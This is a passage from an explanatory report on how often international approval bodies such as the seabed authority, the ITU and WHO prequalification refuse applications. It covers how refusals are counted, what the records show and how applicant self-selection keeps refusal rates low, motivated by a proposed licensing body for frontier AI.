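# Why international approval bodies rarely refuse applications

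## What international approval bodies decide and how a refusal is counted

An international approval body is an organisation whose consent or listing an applicant needs, in law or in practice, before an activity or product goes ahead. Governments have created such bodies for resources that no single country owns, such as the deep seabed and the radio spectrum, and for goods that cross many borders, such as vaccines, wildlife and morphine. Most of these bodies rarely record a refusal. Weak applicants might stay away or drop out early, or the bodies might approve nearly everything that reaches them. The difference matters to anyone designing a new body, such as the proposed international licensing body for frontier AI. Developers would need its approval before they train or release the most capable AI models.

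"Approval" is a different act at each body, so what counts as a refusal also differs. The seabed authority grants an exclusive right to explore, the telecommunication union enters a claim in a register, and the health organisation advises buyers.

### The main bodies

The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which governments established in 1994 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls all mineral activity on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, an area equal to about 54 per cent of the world's oceans. It has so far issued contracts only for exploration, not commercial mining. Governments can apply directly, while state enterprises and private companies need a sponsoring state, meaning a government that belongs to the convention and vouches for the applicant. The Legal and Technical Commission reviews applications first. Its members sit in a personal capacity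 and need qualifications in fields such as mining, oceanology or environmental protection (International Seabed Authority, 2023). The convention provides for 15 members, but Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026) put the number at 41. The Council, which has 36 members, then decides. Any country in the convention is legally required to obtain ISA approval. The ISA holds that the regime also binds the United States, which has not ratified the convention.

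The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works to prevent interference between radio stations, including satellites, in different countries. Only governments file with it, so a satellite operator has to go through its national "administration", which Overheid.nl's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), a text of the ITU's Radio Regulations, defines as the government department responsible for carrying out the treaty. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau examines the filing and issues a favourable or unfavourable finding. A government that disputes the finding can appeal to the Radio Regulations Board. According to an ITU meeting agenda, the United Kingdom did so over some of the frequencies of the O3B-C satellite system. A favourable finding leads to an entry in the Master International Frequency Register, which provides international recognition (Vallet, *Overview of Space Services and Regulatory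 Framework*, 2024). Other governments must then take the satellite into account when they assign their own frequencies. The entry is not a licence, because national authorities issue those. Governments have a treaty duty to notify any frequency use that could cause harmful interference abroad, but the value of a favourable finding lies in the protection it brings.

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines, vaccines, diagnostic tests and other health products for international buyers through a programme called prequalification. The programme started in 1987, and WHO had listed more than 1,700 products by the end of 2025, according to its *Prequalification of health products* (2026). The manufacturer applies, WHO's own assessors and inspectors review the product, and WHO decides whether to list it. Under the programme's formal rules, quoted in WHO's *Procedure to enable prequalification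 of products approved by SRAs* (2025), a listed product is acceptable "in principle" for United Nations agencies to buy. Listing is not legal approval, which WHO's *General Information* on its list of medicines describes as "the sole prerogative of national authorities", so a listed product still needs authorisation in each country that uses it. But a manufacturer that wants donor-funded sales has little choice but to apply, because most international procurement agencies make listing a key requirement of their tenders, according to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*.

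CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, sorts species into appendices that determine how far its members may trade in them. To change a species' status, a member government files a proposal, the CITES Secretariat comments on it, and the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member governments, decides. The decision binds every member that does not enter a formal reservation. Only proposals to loosen trade restrictions resemble applications for approval, so a fair count of refusals would exclude proposals to tighten them. National authorities issue the permits for individual shipments.

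The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) is a panel of independent experts that oversees the United Nations drug treaties. Each government sends it an estimate of the morphine and other narcotic drugs its patients and researchers will need in the coming year. The Board examines and confirms the estimate, but may set its own figure if it disagrees with the government. The confirmed estimates legally limit how much of these drugs a country can import.

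At the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments that form a free-trade area or customs union are legally required to notify the other members, who can then check the agreement against WTO rules. The WTO Secretariat writes a factual account of the agreement, and a committee open to every member, usually the Committee on Regional Trade Agreements, discusses it. The governments need not wait for a verdict before they apply the agreement.

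### From filing to decision

An application to any of these bodies goes through roughly the same stages: filing, a completeness check, a technical review, a recommendation and a decision. The ISA separates these stages most clearly.

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) requires a lot from applicants before anyone looks at the merits of their plans to explore for polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of metal-bearing rock on the ocean floor. Under its regulations (International Seabed Authority, 2013), an applicant pays a fee of 500,000 US dollars when it files. A company also attaches three years of audited accounts and a certificate in which its sponsoring state accepts responsibility under the convention. The applicant sets out its exploration programme, its plans for environmental baseline studies and a preliminary assessment of the harm that exploration might do. It must usually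 propose an area large enough for two mining operations and divide it into halves of equal estimated value, so that the ISA can keep one half in reserve.

Before applying to WHO, a maker of medicines must check that its product appears in a published invitation. A product that does not appear cannot be submitted, so it is never counted as a refusal. For many satellite systems, the longest part of the work also comes before the formal notice. The ITU overview of its space procedures, written after the 2015 revision of the Radio Regulations, explains that a government first publishes its plans. It then negotiates with governments whose stations the new satellite might affect, a step known as coordination. Those governments have four months to respond, and in several types of case, a government that does not respond is treated as having said it is unaffected.

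The completeness check is mostly clerical, though many filings can stop there. Under ITU's *Notification and recording of frequency assignments*, the 2015 text of the relevant article, the Bureau returns a notice that lacks mandatory data, with comments to help the government complete it, unless the government promptly supplies what is missing. WHO screens medicine applications in a similar way and aims to do so within 30 days, a target it met for 80 per cent of them, according to WHO (2024). At the International Seabed Authority (ISA), the Secretary-General acknowledges each application and circulates non-confidential information about it to members, but the Commission judges whether the papers are in order. The checklist in the ISA's *Evaluation by the Legal and Technical Commission of applications for plans* (2011), which concerns a different type of seabed mineral, begins with the applicant's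 eligibility, the form, the sponsorship certificate and the fee.

The Commission then considers whether the applicant has the money and technical ability to do the work and whether it has kept to any earlier contract. It must also determine that the plan provides for effective protection of human health and the marine environment, and that installations will not obstruct sea lanes or intensive fishing. If the application meets these requirements and no bar applies, the Commission must recommend approval. It must not recommend approval if, for instance, the area overlaps with one the Council has already allocated for nodules, or lies where the Council has ruled out mining because of the risk of serious harm.

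An overlap on a map can be judged objectively, but "effective protection" of an ecosystem four kilometres down leaves plenty of room for judgement, even though the secretariat's 2011 note describes these criteria as objective. Some of the evidence also comes from interested parties. Where the applicant is a state enterprise, the sponsoring government itself certifies that the funds are available.

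The Bureau's examination is narrower. It compares the notice with the international table that allocates frequency bands to types of service, and checks whether the government has completed coordination. If coordination has failed, the Bureau may have to work out how likely harmful interference is. WHO's assessors read the manufacturer's data on quality, safety and efficacy, and often send back questions. Its inspectors visit the factory or rely on a recent inspection by a comparable regulator. According to Rethink Priorities, the general target for assessing the dossier is 270 days, or 100 days for a shortened assessment of a product that a trusted regulator has already approved.

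Only the ISA has a significant separate recommendation stage. If the Commission finds that an application breaks the rules, it must give the applicant written reasons and 45 days to amend the application. If the Commission still leans against approval after a second look, it must tell the applicant and allow 30 days for a reply before reporting to the Council. The process can be quick when it goes smoothly. The ISA received UK Seabed Resources' application on 23 May 2012, and the International Seabed Authority's *Report and recommendations of the Legal and Technical Commission to the Council* (2012) is dated 18 July, eight weeks later.

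The Council decides under a special voting procedure that favours approval once the Commission has recommended it. A successful applicant receives a 15-year contract with exclusive rights to explore the area. A weak application has had two formal opportunities for repair before the Council decides, so it would be unsurprising if the Council never refused one, whether the Commission were strict or lenient. The Council's low refusal rate therefore can't count as evidence of leniency unless the Commission's record is examined too.

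### How applications end

Nearly every application ends in one of six ways. The body may return it, defer it by leaving it undecided, approve it as filed, or approve it with changes. The applicant may also withdraw it. The sixth outcome is a formal refusal, in which the competent organ records a decision not to approve the application.

Real cases do not always fit one of these categories, and the ITU's are the hardest to classify. An ITU circular covering the first half of 2025 sorted notified satellite networks into those under examination, those that the Bureau had returned after an unfavourable finding, and those in the register. It had no heading for refusals, but an unfavourable finding is a published decision against the notice, which is about as close to a formal refusal as the ITU comes.

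An unfavourable finding by the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau is often not final. When the Bureau returns a notice because of likely interference, the government can resubmit it and insist that it be registered. The Bureau must then enter it in the register, with a note of the countries whose frequencies were the reason for the objection. A notice that conflicts with the allocation table can also be registered for information if the government undertakes to cause no interference to stations that follow the rules. Counting every unfavourable finding as a refusal therefore gives the ITU a much higher refusal rate than counting final outcomes, so any figure for the ITU needs to state how refusals were counted. It also needs to state whether it counts filings or individual frequencies, because a single filing can partly succeed and partly fail. The British appeal over O3B-C, for example, concerned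 some of the system's frequencies.

Withdrawals are hard to classify because the applicant's motive seldom appears in the file. ITU's user manual *e-Submission of Satellite Network Filings* (2018) says that a government may withdraw a filing and resubmit it with more attachments while the Bureau is still examining it. The record of such a routine withdrawal looks much the same as that of a company that withdraws because an official has told it to expect a refusal. Some ITU filings lapse instead. Under the 2015 rules, the Bureau cancelled a government's advance information if no request for coordination followed within 24 months. Lapses belong with withdrawals because the applicant did not pursue the filing.

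An undecided application may still be under normal review. WHO's *Prequalification Pipeline* consists of products that WHO has accepted for evaluation and is still evaluating. The target is 270 days, so most of last spring's applications should be there. A delay suggests that a decision is being quietly avoided only when an application has waited far longer than a normal review takes. Absence from the WHO list is even weaker evidence, because products whose makers never applied are also absent.

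### Two measures

Two figures summarise these endings. The formal refusal rate is the number of formal refusals divided by the number of formal decisions (approvals plus refusals). The non-approval share is the share of all filed applications that have not been approved, for whatever reason. A hypothetical body with 100 filings shows how much the two can differ.

| Ending | Filings | Formal refusal rate | Non-approval share |
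|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 15 | Left out | Counts as not approved |
| Withdrawn | 20 | Left out | Counts as not approved |
| Left pending | 5 | Left out | Counts as not approved |
| Approved, as filed or with changes | 58 | Counts as a decision | Counts as approved |
| Refused | 2 | Counts as a refusal | Counts as not approved |

The body made 60 formal decisions and refused two applications, a formal refusal rate of 3.3 per cent. Its non-approval share is 2 + 15 + 20 + 5 out of 100, or 42 per cent. It is therefore accurate to say both that the body approves almost everything it decides and that about four in ten applications are not approved.

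If ten of the twenty applicants who withdrew had instead insisted on a decision and been refused, refusals would rise to 12 out of 70 decisions, and the formal refusal rate would rise to 17.1 per cent. The non-approval share would stay at 42 per cent, because the same applicants would hold approvals. The formal rate thus depends heavily on whether applicants who are going to be refused withdraw first. The non-approval share is steadier, but it counts an application with a missing form the same as one for a dangerous project. Neither figure captures self-selection, in which those who expect a refusal do not apply, because both count only filed applications.

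Resubmissions can distort the non-approval share too. If the fifteen returned applicants complete their papers, file again and are approved, the body has 115 filings, of which 42 failed, or 36.5 per cent. But only 27 of the original 100 projects remain without approval. The formal refusal rate falls to 2 in 75, or 2.7 per cent, although the body has become no more lenient.

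## How often seabed, spectrum, medicine and trade bodies refuse

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has approved at least 31 applications to explore the deep seabed and is not known to have refused any. The ITU returns many of the satellite notices it examines, but governments often resubmit them. WHO's performance indicators count the products it lists, not those it rejects. All three records are incomplete, and failed applications are more likely to be missing than successful ones.

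### Seabed exploration contracts

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) had 31 exploration contracts in force on 31 January 2026, according to its *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). Nineteen were for nodules, eight for polymetallic sulphides (metal-rich deposits that form around hot springs on the ocean floor) and four for cobalt-rich crusts on underwater mountains. The earliest two date from March 2001. The most recent, a sulphide contract with India, took effect in September 2025.

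The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has approved at least 31 plans of work, since each of its 31 contracts requires one. Two more applications, one from India and one sponsored by Bahrain, had not been approved when last reported on. That makes at least 33 applications, 94 per cent of which led to a contract.

This count does not prove that the ISA has never formally refused an applicant, because a list of contracts in force leaves out applicants who withdrew or were refused and any contracts that have ended. Settling the question would require checking the Commission's and the Council's records for every session since 2001.

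Even if the Council has never refused an application, 31 decisions are too few to show how strict it is. If a body refuses one application in twenty on average, and each case is independent, the chance that it approves 31 in a row is 0.95^31, or about 20 per cent. If it refuses one in ten, the chance is about 4 per cent. A run of 31 approvals would therefore make a refusal rate of 10 per cent unlikely, but 5 per cent would still be plausible.

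The cases are not really independent either. The 31 contracts belong to only 21 contractors, according to the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), so ten of them were a contractor's second or third. Approving a government's third contract is weaker evidence of the ISA's standards than approving a newcomer's first.

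Contractors can also apply for a five-year extension when their 15-year contracts are running out. The contract list shows 15 extensions between 2016 and 2022. The Council approved six more in March 2026, according to the May update of the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). In July the Commission recommended all three applications then before it, and the Council then extended the disputed Nauru-sponsored contract, covered in Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

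None of the 24 extension applications is known to have been refused, but the test is easy to pass. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) explains that the Commission must recommend an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify moving on to mining. All the contractors pointed out that there are still no rules for commercial mining. The Authority is responsible for writing those rules, so its delay helps every applicant qualify.

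How contractors perform after approval is some evidence of how well the ISA screens them. The Commission reviewed 30 annual reports on work done in 2025 and found that a significant number of contractors had spent much less than they had projected. Many blamed the lack of mining rules, and in most cases the Commission did not treat the underspending as a breach. It was more critical of technical progress. Many contractors had not reported enough about their mining equipment or resource estimates, although some were near the end of their contracts or already in an extension. Marawa Research and Exploration, which has held a contract sponsored by Kiribati since 2015, was still looking for a partner in July 2026.

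The Commission does follow up on weak performance. It had singled out nine contractors and, after two rounds of questions, was satisfied with the answers of eight. It could not review the ninth because of a case before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On balance, the seabed record seems better explained by a readiness to approve nearly everything within the body's power than by standards that keep weak applicants away. The evidence is thin, though, because nobody has counted the companies that considered applying and did not.

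### Seabed applications left undecided

At least four of the 33 known applications, or about 12 per cent, spent time in deferral. Two of them eventually succeeded.

The encyclopaedia article *International Seabed Authority* records two nodule applications in 2008, from Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, each sponsored by the Pacific island state in its name. Nauru Ocean Resources' contract took effect in July 2011 and Tonga Offshore Mining's in January 2012, so both waited roughly three years or more. UK Seabed Resources filed in May 2012 and had a contract in force by the following February. A count made in 2010 would have shown the two 2008 applications as unapproved. Both now count as approvals, and the contract list does not show how long they waited.

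India's two applications make an unusually good comparison because India filed both on the same day, 18 January 2024. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Government of India submits two applications for approval* describes one for sulphides on the Carlsberg Ridge, covering 10,000 square kilometres, and one for crusts on the Afanasy Nikitin Seamount, covering 3,000. The Council approved the sulphides application on 26 July 2024, but the crusts application has not led to a contract.

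The difference was that the seamount lies entirely within an area Sri Lanka has claimed as part of its continental shelf, the seabed over which a coastal state has rights to resources. Such claims go to a separate United Nations body, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. The ISA's own Commission noticed the overlap and sent India questions on 7 March 2024. By the time India replied in May, Sri Lanka had formally asked the ISA to hold the application until the shelf commission made its recommendations.

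In July 2024 the Commission of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) concluded that it was "not in a position to consider this application" until all the processes for fixing the boundary were complete. The ISA's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2024) explains that, under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, the ISA has no competence over the area while the boundary is unsettled. The Commission also pointed to the risk of harming other coastal states' interests.

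The wait could be very long. Farzan (2024), in *Continental Shelf & Cobalt Exploration Conflict*, reported that Sri Lanka's foreign ministry had defended the country's right to claim seabed beyond 200 nautical miles from its coast. The shelf commission had appointed a group to examine the claim in 2016, but the ministry said India had asked for the examination to be put on hold. India's application to the ISA therefore depends on a process that India has helped to stall. India cannot explore the seamount under an ISA contract, just as if the Council had refused. But the ISA never judged India's plans, finances or environmental safeguards, so the case doesn't show how strict it is on those points.

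The Bahrain-sponsored application stalled because of changes on the applicant's side. Impossible Metals Bahrain filed on 8 September 2025. The International Seabed Authority's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2025) gives the proposed exploration area as 74,761 square kilometres of the Pacific, in six blocks that earlier contractors had given up to the ISA's reserve. The Commission reviewed the application in early 2026 and sent the company questions, which it answered on 28 May with an updated application.

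On 24 June, days before the Commission was due to meet again, the company reported material changes involving a transfer of shares, its fundraising and its operational partner, and said it would need some months to sort them out. The Commission postponed the application to its next session, which falls in 2027 according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026). A stricter body might have rejected the application because the company's ownership and funding were unsettled, but the Commission let the company keep its place and correct the application.

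### Satellite filings

The ITU's figures cover two kinds of failure. Its Radiocommunication Bureau can rule a filing "not receivable", meaning it does not accept the filing for examination, or it can examine a notice and return it with an unfavourable finding.

Filings rarely fail in the first way, by being ruled not receivable. ITU's *Data on processing of satellite network filings* (2024) lists 42 such filings in 2020–2023, excluding those in frequency bands that the ITU shares out in advance under international plans. Twenty-four were advance information about planned satellites, twelve were requests for coordination with other governments, and six were final notices for the register. Governments submitted 554 such notices for the first time in those years, so the six are about 1 per cent.

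In 30 of the 42 cases, the government had not replied within 30 days to the Bureau's request for clarification. Three filings arrived by email instead of through the ITU's online system. Three coordination requests concerned satellites that did not need coordination, and three notices lacked the advance information that should have come first. One filing had too many serious errors and another lacked required data. In the last case, the government had not brought the frequencies into use within the seven years allowed.

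None of these decisions is a judgement on whether the satellite would cause interference. Some governments may have lost interest in a satellite and deliberately not answered. The ITU has not charged for filings that are not receivable, and its secretariat warned that governments could use this as a form of "free withdrawal" after the normal 15-day withdrawal period. The figures do not separate these governments from those that missed the deadline by mistake, so anywhere from none to 30 of the cases could be deliberate withdrawals.

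Counting filings also gives large and small ones the same weight. Ten of the coordination requests that failed ranged in size from 4 to 233,998, measured in the units the ITU uses for billing.

Unfavourable findings are far more common. Resubmissions are an indirect measure of them, because a government can resubmit a notice only after the Bureau has returned it. In 2020–2023 governments filed 212 first notices for geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator, and 258 resubmissions. The ITU reports this as a resubmission rate of 122 per cent.

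The rate can exceed 100 per cent because the Bureau may return the same notice twice, first because coordination is incomplete and then because interference is likely. If every network in the count had been resubmitted twice, the 258 resubmissions would have involved 129 networks, equal to 61 per cent of the first notices. The figure would be higher if some networks were resubmitted only once, or if governments abandoned some notices after their return. But some of the resubmissions must concern networks first notified before 2020. There were many more first notices in the early 2000s (587 in 2002–2005), and if the number fell gradually, older cases could inflate the recent rate. The 61 per cent is a rough guide to how often the Bureau returns notices for geostationary satellites, not a measured share of unfavourable findings.

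For satellites in other orbits, there were 342 first notices and 36 resubmissions, a rate of 11 per cent. This figure is misleadingly low because most of these systems need no coordination and so can't be resubmitted. Among those that need coordination, the rate was 68 per cent.

The geostationary rate was only 29 per cent in 2002–2005. The Bureau may have become more likely to find fault, or governments may have become more persistent after a return. Either way, the ITU does not approve everything on first reading. Its lack of formal refusals reflects governments' right to resubmit.

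### Health products

The figures by product type in WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) add up to 112 prequalifications in 2023, 121 in 2024 and 96 in 2025. Finished medicines accounted for 46, 48 and 32 of these, vaccines for 7, 12 and 9, and diagnostic tests for 5, 11 and 13. The rest were active ingredients for medicines, mosquito-control products, and equipment such as vaccine refrigerators.

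The fall in medicines listed, from 48 to 32, is hard to interpret without the number of applications. WHO may have become stricter, or manufacturers may have filed fewer. The department also lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, which may have slowed its work. WHO met the 270-day target for its own share of the work on 91 per cent of the medicines it listed after a full assessment, up from 76 per cent the year before. This is some evidence against a slowdown, but it covers only medicines that were listed.

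*Despite Reforms, WHO 'Prequalification' Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent* (Santos and Fletcher, 2022) describes a review by a research centre at Duke University and the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an advocacy group. Since 2010, WHO had prequalified an average of 47 medicines, 12 vaccines and 8 diagnostic tests a year. The reviewers could not judge the programme's efficiency because WHO did not provide comparable figures on how many applications it received and reviewed.

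They recommended that WHO publish performance indicators and a database of timelines for all prequalified products. WHO's annual report now has a long table of indicators, which count listings and measure the speed of various steps, but none counts rejected or withdrawn dossiers. The proposed database would not have included those dossiers either, since it would cover only prequalified products.

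WHO does give the number of applications for some groups of products. In 2025 it received 26 new applications for diagnostic tests and prequalified 13 tests. The median test took 468 days to get through the process, so most of those 13 must have entered it in an earlier year, and the two figures don't show that half the applications failed. Their ratio would come close to an approval rate if both numbers stayed the same for several years, but the number prequalified more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

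Mpox tests best show what happens to a group of applications from beginning to end. In August 2024, during an international outbreak, WHO invited manufacturers to submit tests for emergency use listing, a faster procedure for products that don't yet have full approval. By November 2025, more than 70 manufacturers had expressed interest, and WHO had held 43 pre-submission meetings with manufacturers, received 16 dossiers and listed 12 products from 10 manufacturers.

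Twelve of the 16 dossiers (75 per cent) had succeeded, and the other four were pending, withdrawn or refused. Far more manufacturers dropped out before filing. The 16 dossiers came from at most 16 manufacturers, so at least 54 of those interested never applied.

This supports the view that approval rates are high because most unsuitable candidates never file, but it does not prove that the 54 had poor tests. Expressing interest takes little effort, and some may have decided that the market was too small, especially as the outbreak waned. WHO declared the international emergency over in September 2025. An emergency procedure may also attract more speculative interest than ordinary prequalification.

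WHO has refused some requests under a separate scheme that lets manufacturers ask for scientific advice while they are still developing a medicine. Stahl (2024), in *Prequalification Team*, reported 12 requests, of which WHO completed ten and rejected two as ineligible for full advice. That is a refusal rate of 17 per cent, but the manufacturers were asking for help in planning their research, and those rejected could still apply for prequalification later.

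### Wildlife, narcotics and trade agreements

Some systems that look international leave refusals to governments. In the simplest case, CITES permits, national authorities issue or refuse them, so there is no international refusal rate. Adding up national refusals would measure how strict national authorities are. CITES could have an international rate only for the proposals that governments submit to its conference, which rejects some of them.

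The drug treaties have a similar arrangement for chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting government can notify the importing government, which may object, and an objection can stop the shipment. The International Narcotics Control Board runs the online system that carries these notices. A high number of objections might mean that governments are vigilant or that many suspicious orders are being placed, but it would be little evidence of whether the Board is willing to refuse anyone. The Board's own power lies in the yearly estimates of medical need.

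A World Trade Organization (WTO) committee reviews regional trade agreements, but governments can apply an agreement without waiting for the result. The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), reviewed them through working parties of member governments. In both systems members normally decide by consensus, so the parties to an agreement can block a finding against themselves. A count of agreements found to break the rules would therefore mostly measure how often governments accept criticism of their own treaties, and a count of zero would not mean that the agreements complied.

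### Which figures can be compared

The table brings the counts together. A dash marks a missing count, and "n/a" means that no international body gives or withholds approval.

| Applications and years | Filed | Returned | Withdrawn | Pending | Approved | Refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed exploration, 2001 to July 2026 | At least 33 | – | – | 2 | At least 31 | None known | International Seabed Authority |
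| Seabed contract extensions, 2016 to 10 July 2026 | At least 24 | – | – | 3 | At least 21 | None known | International Seabed Authority |
| Satellite notices, 2020–2023 | 554 first notices | 6 not receivable; 294 resubmissions after a return | – | – | – | – | ITU |
| Earlier satellite filings, 2020–2023 | – | 36 not receivable | – | – | – | – | ITU |
| All WHO prequalification, 2023–2025 | – | – | – | – | 329 | – | WHO |
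| Diagnostic tests, 2025 | 26 | – | – | – | 13, including earlier filings | – | WHO |
| Mpox tests, August 2024 to November 2025 | 16 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 12 | 0–4 | WHO |
| CITES permits | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | National authorities decide |
| Narcotics pre-export notices | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | Importing governments object |
| Regional trade agreements | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | WTO members review |

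Seabed exploration and mpox tests are the most comparable, because both rows follow whole applications to an outcome. The non-approval share is 2 in 33, or 6 per cent, for the seabed and 4 in 16, or 25 per cent, for the tests. But the seabed figure is a minimum, since withdrawn or refused applications could be missing from both the 2 and the 33. The mpox group is also small and recent, and its share will fall to zero if WHO lists the last four tests. It would therefore be risky to conclude that WHO is stricter than the seabed body.

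The two seabed rows should stay separate because a new applicant has to show that it can do the work, while a contractor seeking an extension mostly has to explain why it has not finished. Combining them would give at least 52 approvals and no known refusals, which would look like much stronger evidence than it is.

The satellite rows can't be compared with the others. One system can appear as advance information, then a coordination request, then a notice, and the notice can come back twice. The 294 resubmissions are steps in a process, whereas the seabed and mpox figures count applicants by their final or current status. To make them comparable, the ITU would have to follow each network from its first filing to registration, cancellation or abandonment.

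WHO could produce a comparable figure more easily, because it already records the date of each application and tracks its progress electronically. Two or three years after a given year's dossiers were filed, it could report how many it had listed, rejected or still had under review, and how many the manufacturers had withdrawn. Readers could then calculate both the formal refusal rate and the non-approval share.

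## How applicants select themselves before they file

Applying to an approval body costs money and time, and an applicant that meets with a refusal gets neither back. A company that expects a refusal therefore has good reason not to file, and its decision leaves no trace in the body's records. Economists describe the choice with a simple inequality. An applicant files only if

chance of approval × reward from approval > cost of applying.

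Trials, surveys and paperwork can cost an applicant far more than the fee. The benefit of approval is what the applicant gains over its next best option, so it is small for a company that can do nearly as well without approval.

### A worked example

Suppose 60 of 100 candidates are sound and 40 are unsound, meaning that a fully informed body would not want to approve them. Each candidate knows whether it is sound. Approval is worth 100 and applying costs 20, so a candidate gains from applying only if its chance of approval is above 20 per cent. Sound candidates have a 95 per cent chance of approval, except at a body that approves everyone.

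| Approval body | Chance that an unsound candidate passes | Applications | Refusals | Formal refusal rate | Unsound candidates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| Lax | 0.6 | 100 | 19 | 19% | 24 |
| Ignores quality | 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 38 |
| Approves everyone | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 40 |

At the strict body, an unsound candidate has a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 100. Applying is therefore worth 10 on average but costs 20, so all 40 unsound candidates stay away. The 60 sound candidates apply, and the body refuses 3 of them by mistake. At the lax body, applying is worth 60 on average to an unsound candidate, so everyone applies, and the body refuses 16 unsound candidates and 3 sound ones.

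The strict body and the body that ignores quality have the same refusal rate, so a rate of 5 per cent could result from excellent screening or from no screening.

The refusal rate also does not rise steadily with strictness. Suppose a lenient body makes its test harder and harder for unsound candidates. Its refusal rate climbs to almost 35 per cent as their chance of passing falls towards 20 per cent. At 20 per cent they stop applying, and the refusal rate drops to 5 per cent. If the body then becomes so strict that sound candidates pass only 70 per cent of the time, it refuses 18 of its 60 applicants, and the rate rises to 30 per cent.

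All this depends on candidates knowing their own quality. If they knew only that 60 in 100 are sound, each would put its chance with the strict body at 61 per cent and apply, and the body would refuse 39 of them. A larger reward would also draw in unsound candidates. If approval were worth 300, a 10 per cent chance would be worth 30, so they would apply and the strict body would again refuse 39. Free second and third attempts also weaken the deterrent, because three independent tries at 10 per cent each give a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once, enough to make filing worthwhile.

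### Deterrence in the theory of drug approval

The formal version of this argument comes mostly from work on medicines. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, used it to explain why regulators commonly approve a drug only if its trial result would be very unlikely for a drug that does nothing, with a cut-off such as 5 or 1 per cent. Ordinary decision theory doesn't justify those cut-offs, because a regulator that simply had to choose between the old treatment and the new one would do better to pick whichever the data favoured, even narrowly.

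Tetenov answered that the standard also affects which drugs companies bring forward. In his model, the company knows whether its innovation works, but the regulator does not. The regulator announces its test, and the company then decides whether to pay for a trial. An ineffective innovation loses money on average if its chance of passing is below the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval, which is the 20 per cent threshold in the example above. Keeping the chance below this ratio protects the regulator against even the worst possible pool of candidates. If companies did not respond to the standard, only rejecting everything would guarantee that protection.

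Assuming the worst possible pool of candidates is pessimistic, but Tetenov thought it often reasonable, because anyone can easily produce thousands of bad ideas. He also noted that a regulator cannot observe the candidates it has already deterred. An approval body therefore can't tell from its own files whether its low refusal rate comes from deterrence.

In a later version of the paper, *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) put the ratio at about 15 per cent for an average Phase III trial, usually the last large trial before approval. A 5 per cent cut-off would then be more than strict enough for the average trial, but it may not be for drugs whose makers have the most to gain.

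*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how the reward for approval can affect who applies. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5 per cent of the time and an effective one 80 per cent. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by applying. If it brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies then applied with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

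In this example, the higher refusal rate accompanies the worse set of approved drugs. When companies submit only effective drugs, the regulator refuses 20 per cent of them. When the larger profit leads every company to apply, it refuses 91 per cent and still approves more ineffective drugs than effective ones. Cutting an ineffective drug's chance of approval to 0.5 per cent would again deter companies with ineffective drugs from applying, since a 0.5 per cent chance of $1 billion is worth only half the cost of the trial.

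Bates and colleagues then applied the calculation to simplified versions of the standards at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming trial costs of $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts, and a company submitting one loses $44 million on average even when approval is worth $10 billion. If one success out of two trials is enough, the placebo passes about 5 per cent of the time and the company gains $444 million on average. The FDA is usually stricter than this second rule, though it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one positive trial and one negative one.

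A regulator can also limit the reward. Bates and colleagues proposed capping a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence, so that an ineffective product earns back no more than the cost of its trial on average. They proved that only schemes with this property protect a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of candidates. However, *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) notes that a demanding standard discourages companies from searching their data for a lucky result only to the extent that collecting data is costly.

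In Tetenov's basic model and that of Bates and colleagues, companies know whether their product works. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, assumed more realistically that the company is also unsure, but better informed than the regulator. The company can run experiments that everyone sees, submit the product or give up. They found that the regulator can deter submissions of the worst products but not of those just below its standard. The products it approves are often, on average, barely good enough.

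Their model also implies that a regulator that makes filing more expensive to deter weak applicants becomes more likely to approve a bad product. The higher cost makes each submission more credible, because only a confident company would pay it, so the regulator approves more of what it receives.

Carpenter and Ting's data give some idea of how much selection happens before filing. They had reliable development records for 16,723 drugs tested on people in the United States, and companies had submitted only 2,789 of these (16.7 per cent) to the FDA. Some of the rest were still in development, and companies must have dropped others because they saw no market, so not all of them count as deterred. Even so, a refusal rate based on the 2,789 would miss most of the failures.

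### Standards that ask for little

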